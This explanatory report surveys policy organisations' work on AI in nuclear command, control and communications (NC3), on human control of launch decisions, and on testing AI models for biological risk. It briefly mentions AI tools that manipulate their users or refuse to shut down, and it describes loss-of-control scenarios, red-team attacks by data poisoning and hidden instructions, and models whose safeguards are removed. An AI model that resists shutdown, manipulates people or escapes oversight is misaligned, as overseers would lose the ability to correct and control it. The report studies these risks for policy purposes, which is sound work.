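A fellow in another FAS program, on AI safety policy, worked out what such testing might involve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard procedure for NC3 and for the upkeep of warheads. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs American nuclear forces, would write it together with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and two Pentagon policy offices. The assessment would work roughly as follows:

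1. Officials consider what a failure could do. Software that predicts how warheads age might leak secret data, but an error in early warning or in advice to leaders could contribute to a war, so those uses get stricter oversight.
2. Testers measure how often the model confabulates, or confidently states something false. Public tests are not enough, because the model has to face the kind of data it would see in service, some of it highly sensitive.
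3. Operators use the system under realistic conditions, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Testers check whether the operators still make the decisions or have begun simply to watch the machine make them.
4. A "red team" attacks the system, for example by corrupting its training data or slipping hidden instructions into what it reads. The testers study how both the software and its operators respond.
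5. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office carries out the assessments with STRATCOM. The results inform the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves military requirements and trade-offs for the American arsenal. The digital office and DARPA would join the council or one of its subcommittees, because its present members know more about weapons than about AI.

The third step is the most valuable, because a model that performs well alone may still mislead an exhausted officer. It is also the hardest to do thoroughly. To be 95% confident that a system mistakes fewer than one in 10,000 harmless signals for an attack, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without an error. They can run that many trials on software in a simulation, but not with a crew of tired officers. Even one error in 10,000 might be too many if real attacks are very rare.

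The memo also sets no pass mark, so one official could approve a system and another reject it on the same results. STRATCOM would help write and carry out the test, then use the systems that passed. Its commander in 2024, General Anthony Cotton, said the command was "exploring all possible technologies" to modernize NC3. He also wanted research on the dangers, but an assessor with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

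### *Converging Risks*

FAS released the project's final report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), in May 2026. It uses a formula from national security planning:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers who might cause harm, what they want and what they can do. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in technology and institutions, and consequence is the damage that follows. Because the three are multiplied, total risk would rise by 73% if AI raised each of them by 20% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). Under this formula, a government that cannot slow AI down can still reduce the risk by fixing weaknesses or preparing for the damage. FAS puts no numbers into the formula and does not present it as a precise model.

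The formula works less well if people lose control of an AI system. A weakness in their oversight could then make the system itself the threat, so the first two terms are no longer separate. FAS acknowledges this problem but keeps the formula, which policymakers already know.

The report describes three common views of where AI is going. In the first, AI is overhyped, and the main dangers are fraud, wasted money and premature use. In the second, it is a powerful but "normal" technology, like electricity, and the danger is in how fallible institutions use it. In the third, it leads to autonomous systems that people may not be able to control. FAS relies mostly on the second and third views and looks for policies that would make sense under either.

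*Converging Risks* covers all three kinds of AI risk, which is unusual for a nuclear organization. FAS considers AI unlikely to help a terrorist group build an advanced nuclear bomb in the near term. It worries more about a "dirty bomb," which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, because AI could help attackers locate a radioactive source, choose a target and predict how the material would spread. They would still have to get hold of the source. Attackers using biology would still need laboratory skill, but AI could help them turn an idea into a dangerous organism so quickly that health authorities could not keep up. FAS thinks cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals may be the most immediate way for AI to cause a disaster.

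The report describes two ways people could lose control of AI. In a "fast takeoff," AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and progress becomes too fast for people to monitor. In "gradual disempowerment," people hand over one decision after another to systems they understand less and less. FAS wrote that current systems did not yet seem to have all the abilities that a loss of control would require. Two months later, leaders of the major AI companies said they might be close to automating AI research, the first step in a fast takeoff. The Arms Control Association quoted this warning to its members in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026).

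FAS first recommends giving government agencies enough expertise to check companies' claims themselves. It also recommends better testing, security and access controls for powerful models, strict rules for high-stakes uses, a head start for defenders, and preparation for failure. A head start might mean letting trusted security teams use a new model to find and fix software flaws before its general release. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the project, does not seem to have dictated the conclusions, since the main recommendations do not include the general pause it sought in 2023. But the institute chose to pay for a project on AI, and so it plainly influenced FAS's choice of subject.

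The report organizes the problem more than it settles it, and leaves policymakers with questions that include what "meaningful human control" requires in each field. Participants at the first workshop had already pointed out that there was no agreement on this. Four of the five major nuclear powers had made political statements in favor of human control without saying what it meant in practice.

### Firebreaks

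The Arms Control Association is working on the same problem with a smaller grant. In October 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York awarded it $500,000 to develop practical safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations. The announcement named the European Leadership Network and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment as partners. The association's *Special Projects and Programs* page, which dates the project to February 2026, lists the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab in place of the Center. The lab is Andrew Reddie's. He is also the senior adviser on FAS's project, so the two organizations rely partly on the same expert.

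According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, researchers have spent a decade describing how AI might cause a nuclear crisis, but their recommendations have been "tentative and scattershot." The partners plan to draw up a list of specific policies, test them in the American setting with tabletop exercises, and then ask experts on other nuclear powers whether the same policies would work in those countries. The Arms Control Association coordinates the project and knows nuclear policy and Congress. The Berkeley lab has experience with war games, and Reddie has published on how to design them. The European Leadership Network will help mainly in the later phase, using its contacts to find experts on other countries' forces.

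The last phase matters because a rule designed for American forces may not suit a country that organizes launch decisions differently. Exercises can also reveal problems that a written review would miss, such as officers under pressure ignoring the second source of information that a rule gives them.

Daryl Kimball, the association's director, described some possible firebreaks in July 2026, at the assembly near Rome that produced the Nobel laureates' declaration. His speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), proposed that AI used for early warning should have no physical connection to the systems that launch weapons, so that a false alarm could mislead people but not fire a missile. It also proposed keeping AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or selecting new ones after a nuclear war had begun. Nuclear-armed states would report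 regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI in command systems. Kimball credited the project's coordinator, Xiaodon Liang, with informing these proposals, but they were the association's positions rather than results of the project's exercises.

Physical separation is the easiest of these measures to understand and probably to adopt, since a government would not have to give up AI in early warning. But it would not stop a human from ordering a launch because the software gave a false picture, which is the mistake that worries many specialists. The restriction on targeting addresses that danger more directly, but it would be hard for other countries to verify, because a ministry could run a forbidden program on an ordinary computer. Regular reports would help only if rivals believed them.

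FAS suggested that AI companies voluntarily refuse to let their systems be used in launch authority. Kimball said that the men who run those companies "cannot be counted on," and called for laws and international agreements. Unlike FAS, he also linked AI to disarmament, and urged governments to give up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation and freeze the number of their long-range launchers. Ending prompt retaliation would reduce the time pressure that makes AI errors dangerous. But governments have resisted such changes for decades, so an AI agreement that depended on these changes might never be reached.

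He also gave evidence that AI is already spreading through American nuclear forces. STRATCOM's current commander, Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help it analyze large amounts of data. This suggests that the window FAS described a year earlier was already closing for some uses, though it does not mean that AI advises anyone on whether to launch.

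### General Shanahan's warning

In September 2026 the association invited retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, to speak in Washington. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) said that the gravest risks might come from AI that changes what commanders believe, speeds up their decisions, and increasingly acts on people's behalf, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons.

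He distinguished nuclear command and control, the authority to direct nuclear forces, from the equipment and software used to exercise it. A government could guard that authority carefully and still let AI influence it through the equipment and software. It could also overlook conventional military systems. AI in a conventional surveillance network, for example, might misread an enemy's movements, and the error might reach the president as established fact. A rule that applied only to NC3 would not cover that network.

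This is a strong argument against treating a human in the loop as enough, but it is also a problem for Firebreaks. If the danger extends through the whole military, no short list of barriers can contain it. Shanahan had made a related point in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, published in the association's journal in 2025. He wrote that war games and exercises are crucial but insufficient, because no model or simulation can capture everything that happens in the nuclear command system during a real crisis. So although the partners' exercises can expose a bad policy, they cannot prove that a good one will work.

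Shanahan concluded in that article that nuclear operations may be the strongest case for applying the precautionary principle, which means holding back until there is good evidence of safety. In his speech he said the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons was an important start. He hoped that Presidents Trump and Xi would begin turning it into concrete measures when they met later that month.

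The Arms Control Association has continued to publish on the question. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a November feature in its journal, is about how to put human control into practice.

### Pugwash in Rome

Pugwash held its own workshop in Rome on July 13, 2026, the day before the laureates' assembly opened. According to Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, 20 specialists from computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry took part. They discussed the general challenges of AI, its use in nuclear warning and command, its use in arms control, and what people who want to govern AI could learn from past agreements on weapons of mass destruction.

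They came closer than FAS had to saying what meaningful human control requires. Decision-makers must understand the system they use, be able to challenge its output, have an independent assessment to compare it with, and have enough time and authority to reject it. Someone who approves a recommendation without these has control in name only. This test is hard to meet when a president may have only about 15 minutes to decide. If software saves five minutes but a careful commander needs six to check its work, the president ends up with less time.

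The workshop's practical suggestions were more technical than a general promise of human control. They included:

- stronger proof that an order or a warning is genuine;
- interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions are met;
- systems that fail in ways their operators can see and manage;
- limits on silent software updates, which could change how a system behaves after it has passed its tests;
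- an agreement not to attack nuclear command systems;
- more openness about the tasks for which each country uses AI.

A country could adopt most of the technical measures alone, for its own safety, without trusting a rival. The last two depend on other governments. Pugwash nevertheless argued that the difficulty of verification should not delay agreement on basic norms, above all that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a norm would give governments a standard to hold each other to, but it might do less to reassure a frightened country in a crisis. Participants at FAS's first workshop had warned that states may assume the worst about each other, including that a rival has connected its warning system directly to its missiles.

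The workshop also considered how AI might help arms control. AI could search satellite images, identify possible nuclear tests, and help inspectors where a government limits their access. But the same surveillance could expose the hidden missiles of a country that had not agreed to inspections. Pugwash therefore warned against treating arms control simply as a way to gather information. Unlike AI surveillance, an inspection agreement also makes each side's behavior more predictable.

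Pugwash's summary says that it reflects a range of views and is not a consensus statement, but it does not say who disagreed about what. Some of its positions are hard to reconcile. It recommends governing military uses of AI rather than trying to regulate all AI development. That approach would leave out most proposals for addressing risk from frontier AI itself. Yet its options for future work include a global industry association for AI safety and an international standard-setting organization, and both could reach well beyond nuclear weapons.

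The Rome meeting was about the size of the first Pugwash conference, but its purpose was to help different professions understand each other, whereas the challenge in 1957 was to get scientists from rival countries into the same room. Participants in Rome saw the same gap in knowledge between AI companies and governments that FAS's participants had described, and they particularly welcomed the people from industry. Pugwash's summary lists the participants' fields but not their countries, so it is hard to tell whether the workshop also connected rival states. Pugwash still holds meetings of the older kind. That same month it organized a dialogue in Armenia about European security after the war in Ukraine, which the chair of the Arms Control Association attended.

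### Stimson and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation

Stimson's AI work began outside its nuclear program. In 2023 its Strategic Foresight Hub, which studies long-term trends, and Microsoft started a fellowship on responsible AI for people from developing countries. The fellowship covers how AI affects their societies, a subject that has little to do with nuclear command or with Stimson's workshops for India and Pakistan.

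The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has done less and has mostly published short articles. In one of them, *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (July 2025), summer intern Jack Higgins suggested using several AI programs trained on different data, so that bad data would be less likely to mislead all of them at once. He also wanted warning systems that could keep working if the AI failed. Both ideas are sensible. The center returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026), which discussed AI in the modernization of NC3.

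### Grants and permanent staff

For the most part, the Arms Control Association has added AI work through a partner or a single grant and has not built a permanent team. It gave Firebreaks to Liang, a senior policy analyst, and Michael Klare, a senior fellow, also works on AI. For its September event it brought in Shanahan and three panelists from Stanford, MIT and the Council on Foreign Relations. In an August 2026 newsletter, it told members that it was working to "fortify our existing capacity" on AI and asked for donations. The newsletter listed 12 recent press appearances, only two of which were about AI. Most of the others concerned Iran, Saudi Arabia and American nuclear strategy.

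Pugwash fits the description too, since its role in Rome was to bring outside experts together. The participants encouraged its leaders to continue, but Pugwash announced no new staff or program in its summary.

FAS is an exception because it has AI specialists whose jobs do not depend only on the Future of Life Institute's project. Besides the Global Risk program, it has an Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Policy team, whose members helped with the project. Stephenson is an associate director for that subject, and Clara Langevin is a senior manager for AI policy. The AI specialists work outside the nuclear team, much as the Carnegie Endowment's do, but the grant brought the two groups together for a while. One FAS staff member who had begun in nuclear nonproliferation wrote afterward in an FAS post that the project had changed their view of existential risk, which had centered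 on nuclear weapons.

The nuclear specialists at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also run their own technology project. *FAS Receives $500k Grant On Emerging Disruptive Technologies* (2025) announced two years of funding from the Carnegie Corporation for work with the British American Security Information Council on whether new technology can track missiles on mobile launchers and at sea. Nuclear specialists and AI researchers had disagreed about much the same question at RAND's 2017 workshop.

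## The Nuclear Threat Initiative's AI programs

While FAS and the Arms Control Association relied on project grants for much of their AI work, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) set up FutureSafe, a program with its own vice president, in early 2025. The program's first head has since left, and most of NTI's recent AI work has come from its older nuclear and biology programs.

### How FutureSafe began

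The idea came partly from NTI's Science and Technology Advisory Group, whose members work in universities, government and business. They were concerned about American plans to replace aging missiles, submarines and bombers, at a cost of $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion over several decades. The replacements follow a Cold War design, and they thought fast-moving commercial technology might make that design unsafe. NTI also began a series of talks on new technology in 2024, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt gave the first, according to NTI's *FutureSafe Innovation Forum*.

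Dimitri Kusnezov, who came to run FutureSafe, is a theoretical physicist who taught at Yale for more than a decade. He was later chief scientist of the National Nuclear Security Administration and a senior Energy Department official for AI, then ran science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security until January 10, 2025. NTI's *Announcing FutureSafe* gave him a broad assignment, including AI in modernizing nuclear weapons and new tools for detecting proliferation. NTI's biology program, NTI | bio, would lead the work on AI and biology.

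The advisory group met in Washington on January 30. Besides AI, its members discussed space technology and how a nuclear explosion would affect global trade and finance. NTI reported that Kusnezov told them the surprises might come from combinations of technologies. FutureSafe's first study took the same approach.

In April 2025, ExchangeMonitor's *CEO and COO of Nuclear Threat Initiative stepping down* (2025) reported that NTI's chief executive, Ernest Moniz, and its president, Joan Rohlfing, would both leave their posts that year. Moniz, a former energy secretary, had worked with Kusnezov in government. Rohlfing, who had been at NTI since its founding, left in June to start a company with her son, Triastron, that would use AI to reduce nuclear risk. NTI's *Statement by the EASLG* describes Triastron as building "technology to prevent nuclear war," without mentioning a product or customer.

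Christine Wormuth took over on November 17, as NTI (2025) had announced. She had been the Pentagon's top policy official and later secretary of the Army, and had also directed a defense research center at RAND. Kusnezov stayed for at least a few weeks under her. In December he discussed FutureSafe on NatSec Tech's podcast episode *Dimitri Kusnezov on the Opportunities at the Intersection of AI* (2025), arguing that only technology could counter the new threats. NTI's *Dimitri Kusnezov, PhD* now lists him as former staff. NTI does not appear to have announced a successor, so it is unclear who, if anyone, runs FutureSafe as a separate program.

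### The November 2025 study

FutureSafe published its first study, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), the month Wormuth arrived. The study drew on interviews with 32 specialists. The Hess Foundation and two couples, Steven and Alison Krausz and Ray and Meredith Rothrock, funded it.

In the interviews, the team asked how combinations of new technologies could raise the risk of nuclear use, how they could help prevent it, and how they made it more or less likely. It also asked whether the people responsible for nuclear forces were considering these effects, which effects deserved more attention, and who should pay for and govern the response.

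One of the three risks raised in the answers is that nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable in new ways, especially through the people who run them. The study gives the example of one author's father, a military meteorologist posted to Montana in 1969. He usually carried less than $10 and ordered from a catalog once a year, so a foreign spy could have learned very little about him. His successors carry smartphones, and data brokers sell some of what the phones record. AI could search this data for people with nuclear duties, then send each of them messages designed to deceive, distract or blackmail them. One interviewee imagined an attack prepared over years that would disable a tenth or more of a country's ability to retaliate.

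A conflict could also turn nuclear in new ways. Armies increasingly depend on commercial satellites, which makes the satellites targets. Conventional weapons can reach nuclear forces more easily than before, and a government might mistake a conventional attack on those forces for the start of a nuclear one. In June 2025, after the interviews ended, Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones launched from trucks parked nearby, reportedly hitting bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

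The last risk is nuclear proliferation and terrorism. Interviewees feared that AI would help people enrich uranium in secret, by making specialist knowledge easier to find or by discovering new methods. Fueling one large reactor for a year takes about 100,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. This is many times what a single bomb requires, so a plant too small to be commercially useful could be large enough for a weapon. AI might eventually make the material for a bomb easier to produce, which complicates Ankit Panda's reassurance that material, more than knowledge, limits the spread of nuclear weapons. But the interviewees also stressed how hard it is to build and maintain these weapons.

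The three opportunities roughly mirror the risks:

- **Better warning.** AI could combine data from more sensors and reduce false alarms.
- **Forces that are harder to disable.** Large groups of small satellites could replace a few expensive ones. Shirley Ann Jackson, a physicist, suggested planting fake profiles of missile officers in commercial data, so that an attempt to target them would set off an alarm.
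- **Better arms control.** A "zero-knowledge proof" is a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. One interviewee thought it could let a country show that its warheads were inside a declared area without revealing exactly where.

Shaw and colleagues recommended that Congress create a commission on nuclear security and new technology, modeled on the AI commission that Schmidt chaired. That commission urged the government in 2021 to state publicly that only humans can authorize nuclear use. Shaw and colleagues also wanted new government offices to bring commercial technology into the nuclear complex faster, including one that would copy the Space Development Agency.

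The second recommendation fits poorly with the rest of the study. Shaw and colleagues warn that AI fails in unpredictable ways and that commercial technology has created many of the new dangers, yet they want the organizations that run nuclear weapons to adopt it faster. FAS's policy options, by contrast, included new testing and approval each time an AI tool took on a riskier job. The two approaches could be combined if the new offices had to meet such requirements, but Shaw and colleagues do not propose any.

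### Corrupted information and the human in the loop

The study's most distinctive argument is that human control over nuclear weapons can fail even if no machine takes over. A president with sole authority to launch and good judgment could still make a terrible decision because someone had tampered with the evidence. One interviewee called the result "good decisions based on bad information."

An enemy could use false information to fake signs of an attack and provoke a mistaken launch, or to make a president doubt a genuine warning. It could also spread doubt about whether American forces were ready or loyal, so that the president would not trust them to carry out an order. It could do all this without breaking into the warning system, by working through social media, faked recordings of trusted advisers or the data that staff use to write briefings.

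AI could also mislead a president even if no enemy is involved. A language model can produce a detailed, polished briefing in seconds. The president may assume that experienced people have weighed its contents, because until recently such a briefing would have taken them hours to write. Each person who handles the briefing might assume that someone else has checked it when nobody has.

American policy already covers part of this problem. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear weapons, so it applied to the people who supply information as well as the one who gives the order. But analysts can be fooled too, and adding people helps only if some of them can check a separate source.

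An enemy's deliberate deception is harder to catch than an accidental false alarm, such as the one in 1979, because the enemy can try to fool several sources at once. Edward Geist of RAND, whom Shaw and colleagues cite, expects AI to make false data easier to plant than to detect. If he is right, past success in catching accidental alarms before they led to war is a poor guide to whether deception would be caught.

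The study's remedies are less convincing than its diagnosis. It suggests having several different AI models vote on whether a warning is real, but an enemy could feed all of them the same false data. It also suggests keeping secure digital records of the data used to train a model, which could reveal later tampering but not whether the original data was true.

### What the interviews can establish

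Interviews are a reasonable way to start on a subject where much of the evidence is secret. They can reveal dangers that a specialist in one field would miss, and the Ukrainian attack gave some support to the concern about conventional strikes on nuclear forces. But the authors did not seek a consensus, and they say that no interviewee necessarily shares all the views in the study. They usually write that "several" or "multiple" interviewees made a point, without giving numbers, so readers cannot tell whether a fear was common or came from a few people. The study also does not estimate how likely any of the dangers is.

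At least six of the 32 people NTI interviewed had a role there, including Moniz and Kusnezov, who ran the program that produced the study. The other four were board members: Des Browne, the vice chair; Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Jackson, whose appointment NTI announced in *Shirley Ann Jackson, a National Leader in Science and Technology*; and Ray Rothrock. The list of interviewees includes an NTI role only for Moniz and Browne.

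Rothrock's position is the most awkward. He is a venture investor who helped pay for the study and gave an interview for it, and the study quotes his book on digital resilience. NTI's board later elected him its chair. His knowledge of cybersecurity is a good reason to interview him, and there is no sign that he improperly influenced the findings. But the study depends on its choice of experts, so it would be more persuasive if fewer of them came from the organization that published it.

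The study would also have benefited from interviewing more people who build AI. The interviewees included weapons laboratory officials, retired admirals, a utility executive and the novelist Cory Doctorow, but none was listed as working for a company that develops leading AI models. This is a serious gap in a study of how commercial innovation is changing nuclear security. The study proposed that NTI spend the next year testing the findings with a new expert group, which could have filled the gap.

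The study focuses on AI in nuclear systems and on the technology around them. It covers AI-assisted weapons development mainly in discussing uranium enrichment. It addresses risk from frontier AI itself only briefly, in a passage about AI tools that manipulate their users or refuse to turn themselves off.

### AI-informed fail-safe reviews

In September 2026 Isabelle Williams, who co-wrote the study, called on every nuclear-armed country to examine how AI affects the safety of its weapons. She made the proposal in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*.

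NTI promoted fail-safe reviews before it connected them with AI. In these reviews, independent experts look for ways a country's nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorization. They examine the weapons and related systems, including those for warning and command, and recommend fixes. Congress required a U.S. review in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, and the resulting study is classified.

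Williams argues that AI weakens three assumptions that such reviews have generally relied on: that systems behave as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that tests can show whether a technology is reliable. An electronic lock on a warhead fits these assumptions fairly well, because engineers can specify what it should do and test whether it does so. A language model that summarizes intelligence does not fit them well, because it can give different answers to similar questions and people may rely on it more as they get used to it.

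An AI-informed review would therefore have to cover more than launch equipment. Williams lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and advice to leaders as places where AI could influence a nuclear decision. Reviewers would first have to find out where AI is used, which may be difficult when it is built into commercial software.

A government can conduct a fail-safe review without negotiating a treaty or giving its secrets to a rival. This makes the idea more realistic than most arms control proposals, but a rival has no way to know whether the review was thorough. The reviews are also periodic, and a supplier could change an AI model many times between them. Reviews would work better if a major software change also triggered a new check, much like the limits on silent updates that Pugwash's workshop suggested.

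NTI took the idea to Beijing in November 2026, at its third dialogue with Chinese experts and former officials on fail-safe reviews. NTI reported that participants worked on shared principles for reviews and compared views on how AI might create new nuclear risks. Wormuth led the American group, which included three members of NTI's nuclear program and Rebecca Hersman of GovAI, a research group on AI governance. All took part in a personal capacity, as is usual in Track 2 dialogue.

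### The AIxBio Global Forum

Judging by its partners and products, NTI's work on AI and biology looks larger than its work on AI and nuclear weapons. It runs mainly through the AIxBio Global Forum, which brings AI developers together with biologists and policymakers to reduce the risk of AI-assisted weapons development. More than 50 experts attended a pair of online meetings that two of the forum's working groups held one fall. Teran, a consultant to NTI, wrote that the attendees included people from major AI companies.

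One of those groups tracks new capabilities and their risks. It publishes regular "horizon scans," and the spring 2026 edition reported steady progress in protein design and growing investment by AI companies in the life sciences. NTI has also proposed managed access to biological AI tools, under which developers would decide who may use the riskier ones instead of releasing them to everyone.

The other group works on safeguards for the tools themselves. Because even patched DNA screening software misses some AI-redesigned proteins, NTI and the company Lattice Automation built a prototype that records how a genetic sequence was made. The prototype logs each time someone generates or changes the sequence and signs the record with a cryptographic key. The record stays with the sequence, so a DNA manufacturer can see where the design came from.

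Records kept by design software would help a manufacturer investigate a suspicious order whose sequence did not resemble any known danger. They would be less useful against someone who designed a sequence with software that keeps none. Manufacturers could refuse orders without a record, but honest customers would then need compatible software too, so the system depends on many companies adopting it.

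NTI's AI projects, like its earlier biosecurity projects, aim to produce a standard or tool that others can use. One of those earlier projects was a shared tool for screening DNA orders, which a separate organization, IBBIS, now manages. Another, the Bio Funders Compact, helps research funders spot proposals that need a closer safety review.

### Testing AI models for biological ability

In the summer of 2026, NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese organization, started the forum's newest and most international working group, on how to test AI models for dangerous biological abilities. The group's members come from organizations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that develop or conduct tests. SecureBio, which runs such tests, gives technical advice.

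AI companies use test results to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards or restricted access. But two laboratories can get different results from what seems to be the same model if one gives it a web browser, allows it more time to reason, or uses harder questions. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) gives the example of a model whose score changes when testers set its reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max," a setting they do not always report.

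The term "biological evaluation" also covers three different kinds of test, which NTI separates as follows.

| Kind of test | What testers do | What a result can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Give an AI system biological tasks | How well that system does those tasks under those conditions | That a low-scoring system lacks the ability, unless the test was sensitive and drew out its best work |
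| Safeguard evaluation | Try to get harmful help despite the system's controls | Whether the controls work in the version tested | Whether the underlying model has the dangerous ability |
| Uplift study | Compare people who have AI with people who do not | How much AI helped those people with those tasks | How much it would help other people or in other conditions |

For example, a model that refuses every dangerous request would do well on a safeguard evaluation, but someone who obtained the model and removed its controls might still get dangerous information from it. A capability evaluation of the model without those controls would be better evidence of that risk.

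Uplift studies come closest to testing whether AI makes an attacker more capable, the question that worries governments. They are also expensive because they need many participants. If 10% of people can complete a laboratory task without AI and 20% can with it, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A study with 20 people in each group would usually miss this doubling in the success rate.

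None of these tests measures biological risk directly. To estimate risk, researchers also have to specify the attacker, the attacker's resources and the steps that lead to harm, then find evidence that AI removes an obstacle at one of those steps. A high score on a biology exam means little if the attacker still lacks materials or laboratory skill. Help with a failed experiment could matter much more, since it might get the attacker past a step that had been impossible. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a SecureBio researcher, describes tests of AI-written procedures in real laboratories, which are better evidence on this point than written exams.

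NTI's group plans to publish common terms, a template for reporting results and a list of research priorities. A classification from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, already sorts biological tests by method and subject. The group wants to add to it by describing what each kind of result can prove. It will also give its members the same test result and ask what they would do. If they disagree, the exercise should show whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or accept different levels of risk.

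The group's members may discuss only public information, in general terms, and may not share exact prompts, ways around a model's safeguards or biological procedures. The group does not publish its membership, and participants may not reveal who said what. It will not test or certify models itself.

These limits make it easier for Chinese and American organizations to take part, because nobody has to give a competitor or a foreign government anything secret. They also restrict what the group can achieve, because companies may keep their most worrying results private. Members could agree on how to report a test and still not know how dangerous a particular model is. Even so, governments would need comparable tests before they could agree on any limit based on what models can do. Otherwise, a government might suspect cheating when two laboratories got different results only because they ran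 the test differently.

### Who does the work

Most of the people in NTI's AI work are nuclear or biosecurity specialists. Williams is a senior director in the Global Nuclear Policy Program. Patricia Jaworek, who co-wrote the 2025 study with Williams, is a director there and works on arms control between the United States and Russia. Both added AI to their existing nuclear work. In September 2026, NTI was advertising for another senior member of the nuclear program, according to its job posting *Senior Program Officer/Director, Global Nuclear Policy Program (GNPP)*.

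Biosecurity specialists have taken on AI in much the same way. Jaime Yassif ran NTI | bio when FutureSafe began and led its work on AI and biology. Jake Jordan took over the biology program in March 2026. According to NTI, he had previously been a senior director there from 2018 to 2020.

Kusnezov was the clearest case of someone NTI hired to work on AI. Kevin Park, a recent graduate in international security, supported FutureSafe as a program associate but left before the study came out. Douglas Shaw, the study's lead author and a senior adviser to FutureSafe, came to NTI from university administration. He is also a nuclear specialist who worked on securing nuclear material in Ukraine and taught nuclear policy for two decades. The fifth author, Pravin Rajan, had founded a company that applied machine learning to financial markets, but the study does not list him as NTI staff.

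NTI differs from the Carnegie Endowment, which hired a largely separate group of technology scholars. NTI's approach keeps AI work close to people who understand nuclear command or disease, and the work could continue after Kusnezov left. But it leaves NTI dependent on outside partners for knowledge of AI. The biology program has found such partners in SecureBio, Concordia AI and the AI companies, while the nuclear study relied mostly on people from the nuclear and defense fields.

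## European institutes: SIPRI, the European Leadership Network and others

A foundation and two couples paid for NTI's study of AI and nuclear weapons. In Europe, governments and the European Union (EU) pay for more of this work, and the institutes follow UN and EU negotiations closely. Many of their researchers came to AI through the laws of war. Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can find, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

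### SIPRI and the laws of war

After its 2020 study of AI and nuclear stability, SIPRI turned mostly to other AI subjects. Its list of AI publications has 17 entries from March 2023 to February 2026. Eight are about autonomous weapons or other conventional military uses of AI. Four are about nuclear weapons, and the earliest came out in September 2024. The list omits at least one report, a 2024 report on autonomous weapons.

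Vincent Boulanin, who led the 2020 study, now directs SIPRI's Governance of AI Programme. SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence* lists four other researchers in the program, three of whom have written about autonomous weapons. The nuclear specialists have a separate program under Wilfred Wan. In *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Wan (2025) warned that political tension and fast-moving technology were eroding long-standing protections against weapons of mass destruction. The two programs cooperate, and Jules Palayer of the AI program co-wrote one of the nuclear papers.

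Members of SIPRI's AI program attended the first UN exchanges on military AI, in Geneva in June 2026. That March, SIPRI and Canada's defense department had presented a report on buying military AI responsibly at the talks on autonomous weapons. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), most states in those talks accepted that people must exercise "context-appropriate human control and judgment." Austria and Pakistan argued that the law already requires this, while the United States considered it only useful guidance. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 for further work toward an agreement. The United States voted against, having supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

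The legal approach covers only part of the nuclear problem. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, among other things, but they do not protect strategic stability. A drone that accurately located mobile missile launchers and harmed no civilians might be lawful and still make nuclear war more likely.

The legal debate has been better preparation for defining human control. In October 2025, SIPRI reported that states still do not agree on what human control means for nuclear decisions. Participants in FAS's first workshop had reported the same.

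### How conventional AI could start a nuclear war

In June 2025, SIPRI (2025) published a paper, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Palayer on AI outside nuclear systems. Their main concern was entanglement, meaning that conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander missiles can carry either kind of warhead. The Carnegie Corporation had paid the Carnegie Endowment to study entanglement ten years earlier.

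Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguished three ways for a conventional war to turn nuclear, and AI could contribute to each:

- **Deliberate escalation.** A government decides that using nuclear weapons is its best choice. It might do so if autonomous conventional weapons threatened to destroy its missiles.
- **Inadvertent escalation.** A government crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to. It might use AI in a cyberattack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the rival might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack.
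- **Accidental escalation.** Someone acts by mistake or without authority, perhaps after software misidentifies a threat.

General Shanahan gave much the same warning about conventional systems in Washington in 2026. The paper left open whether AI creates new risks or worsens old ones. That September, SIPRI asked diplomats and experts this question at a workshop built around three scenarios. Some of the participants came from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states.

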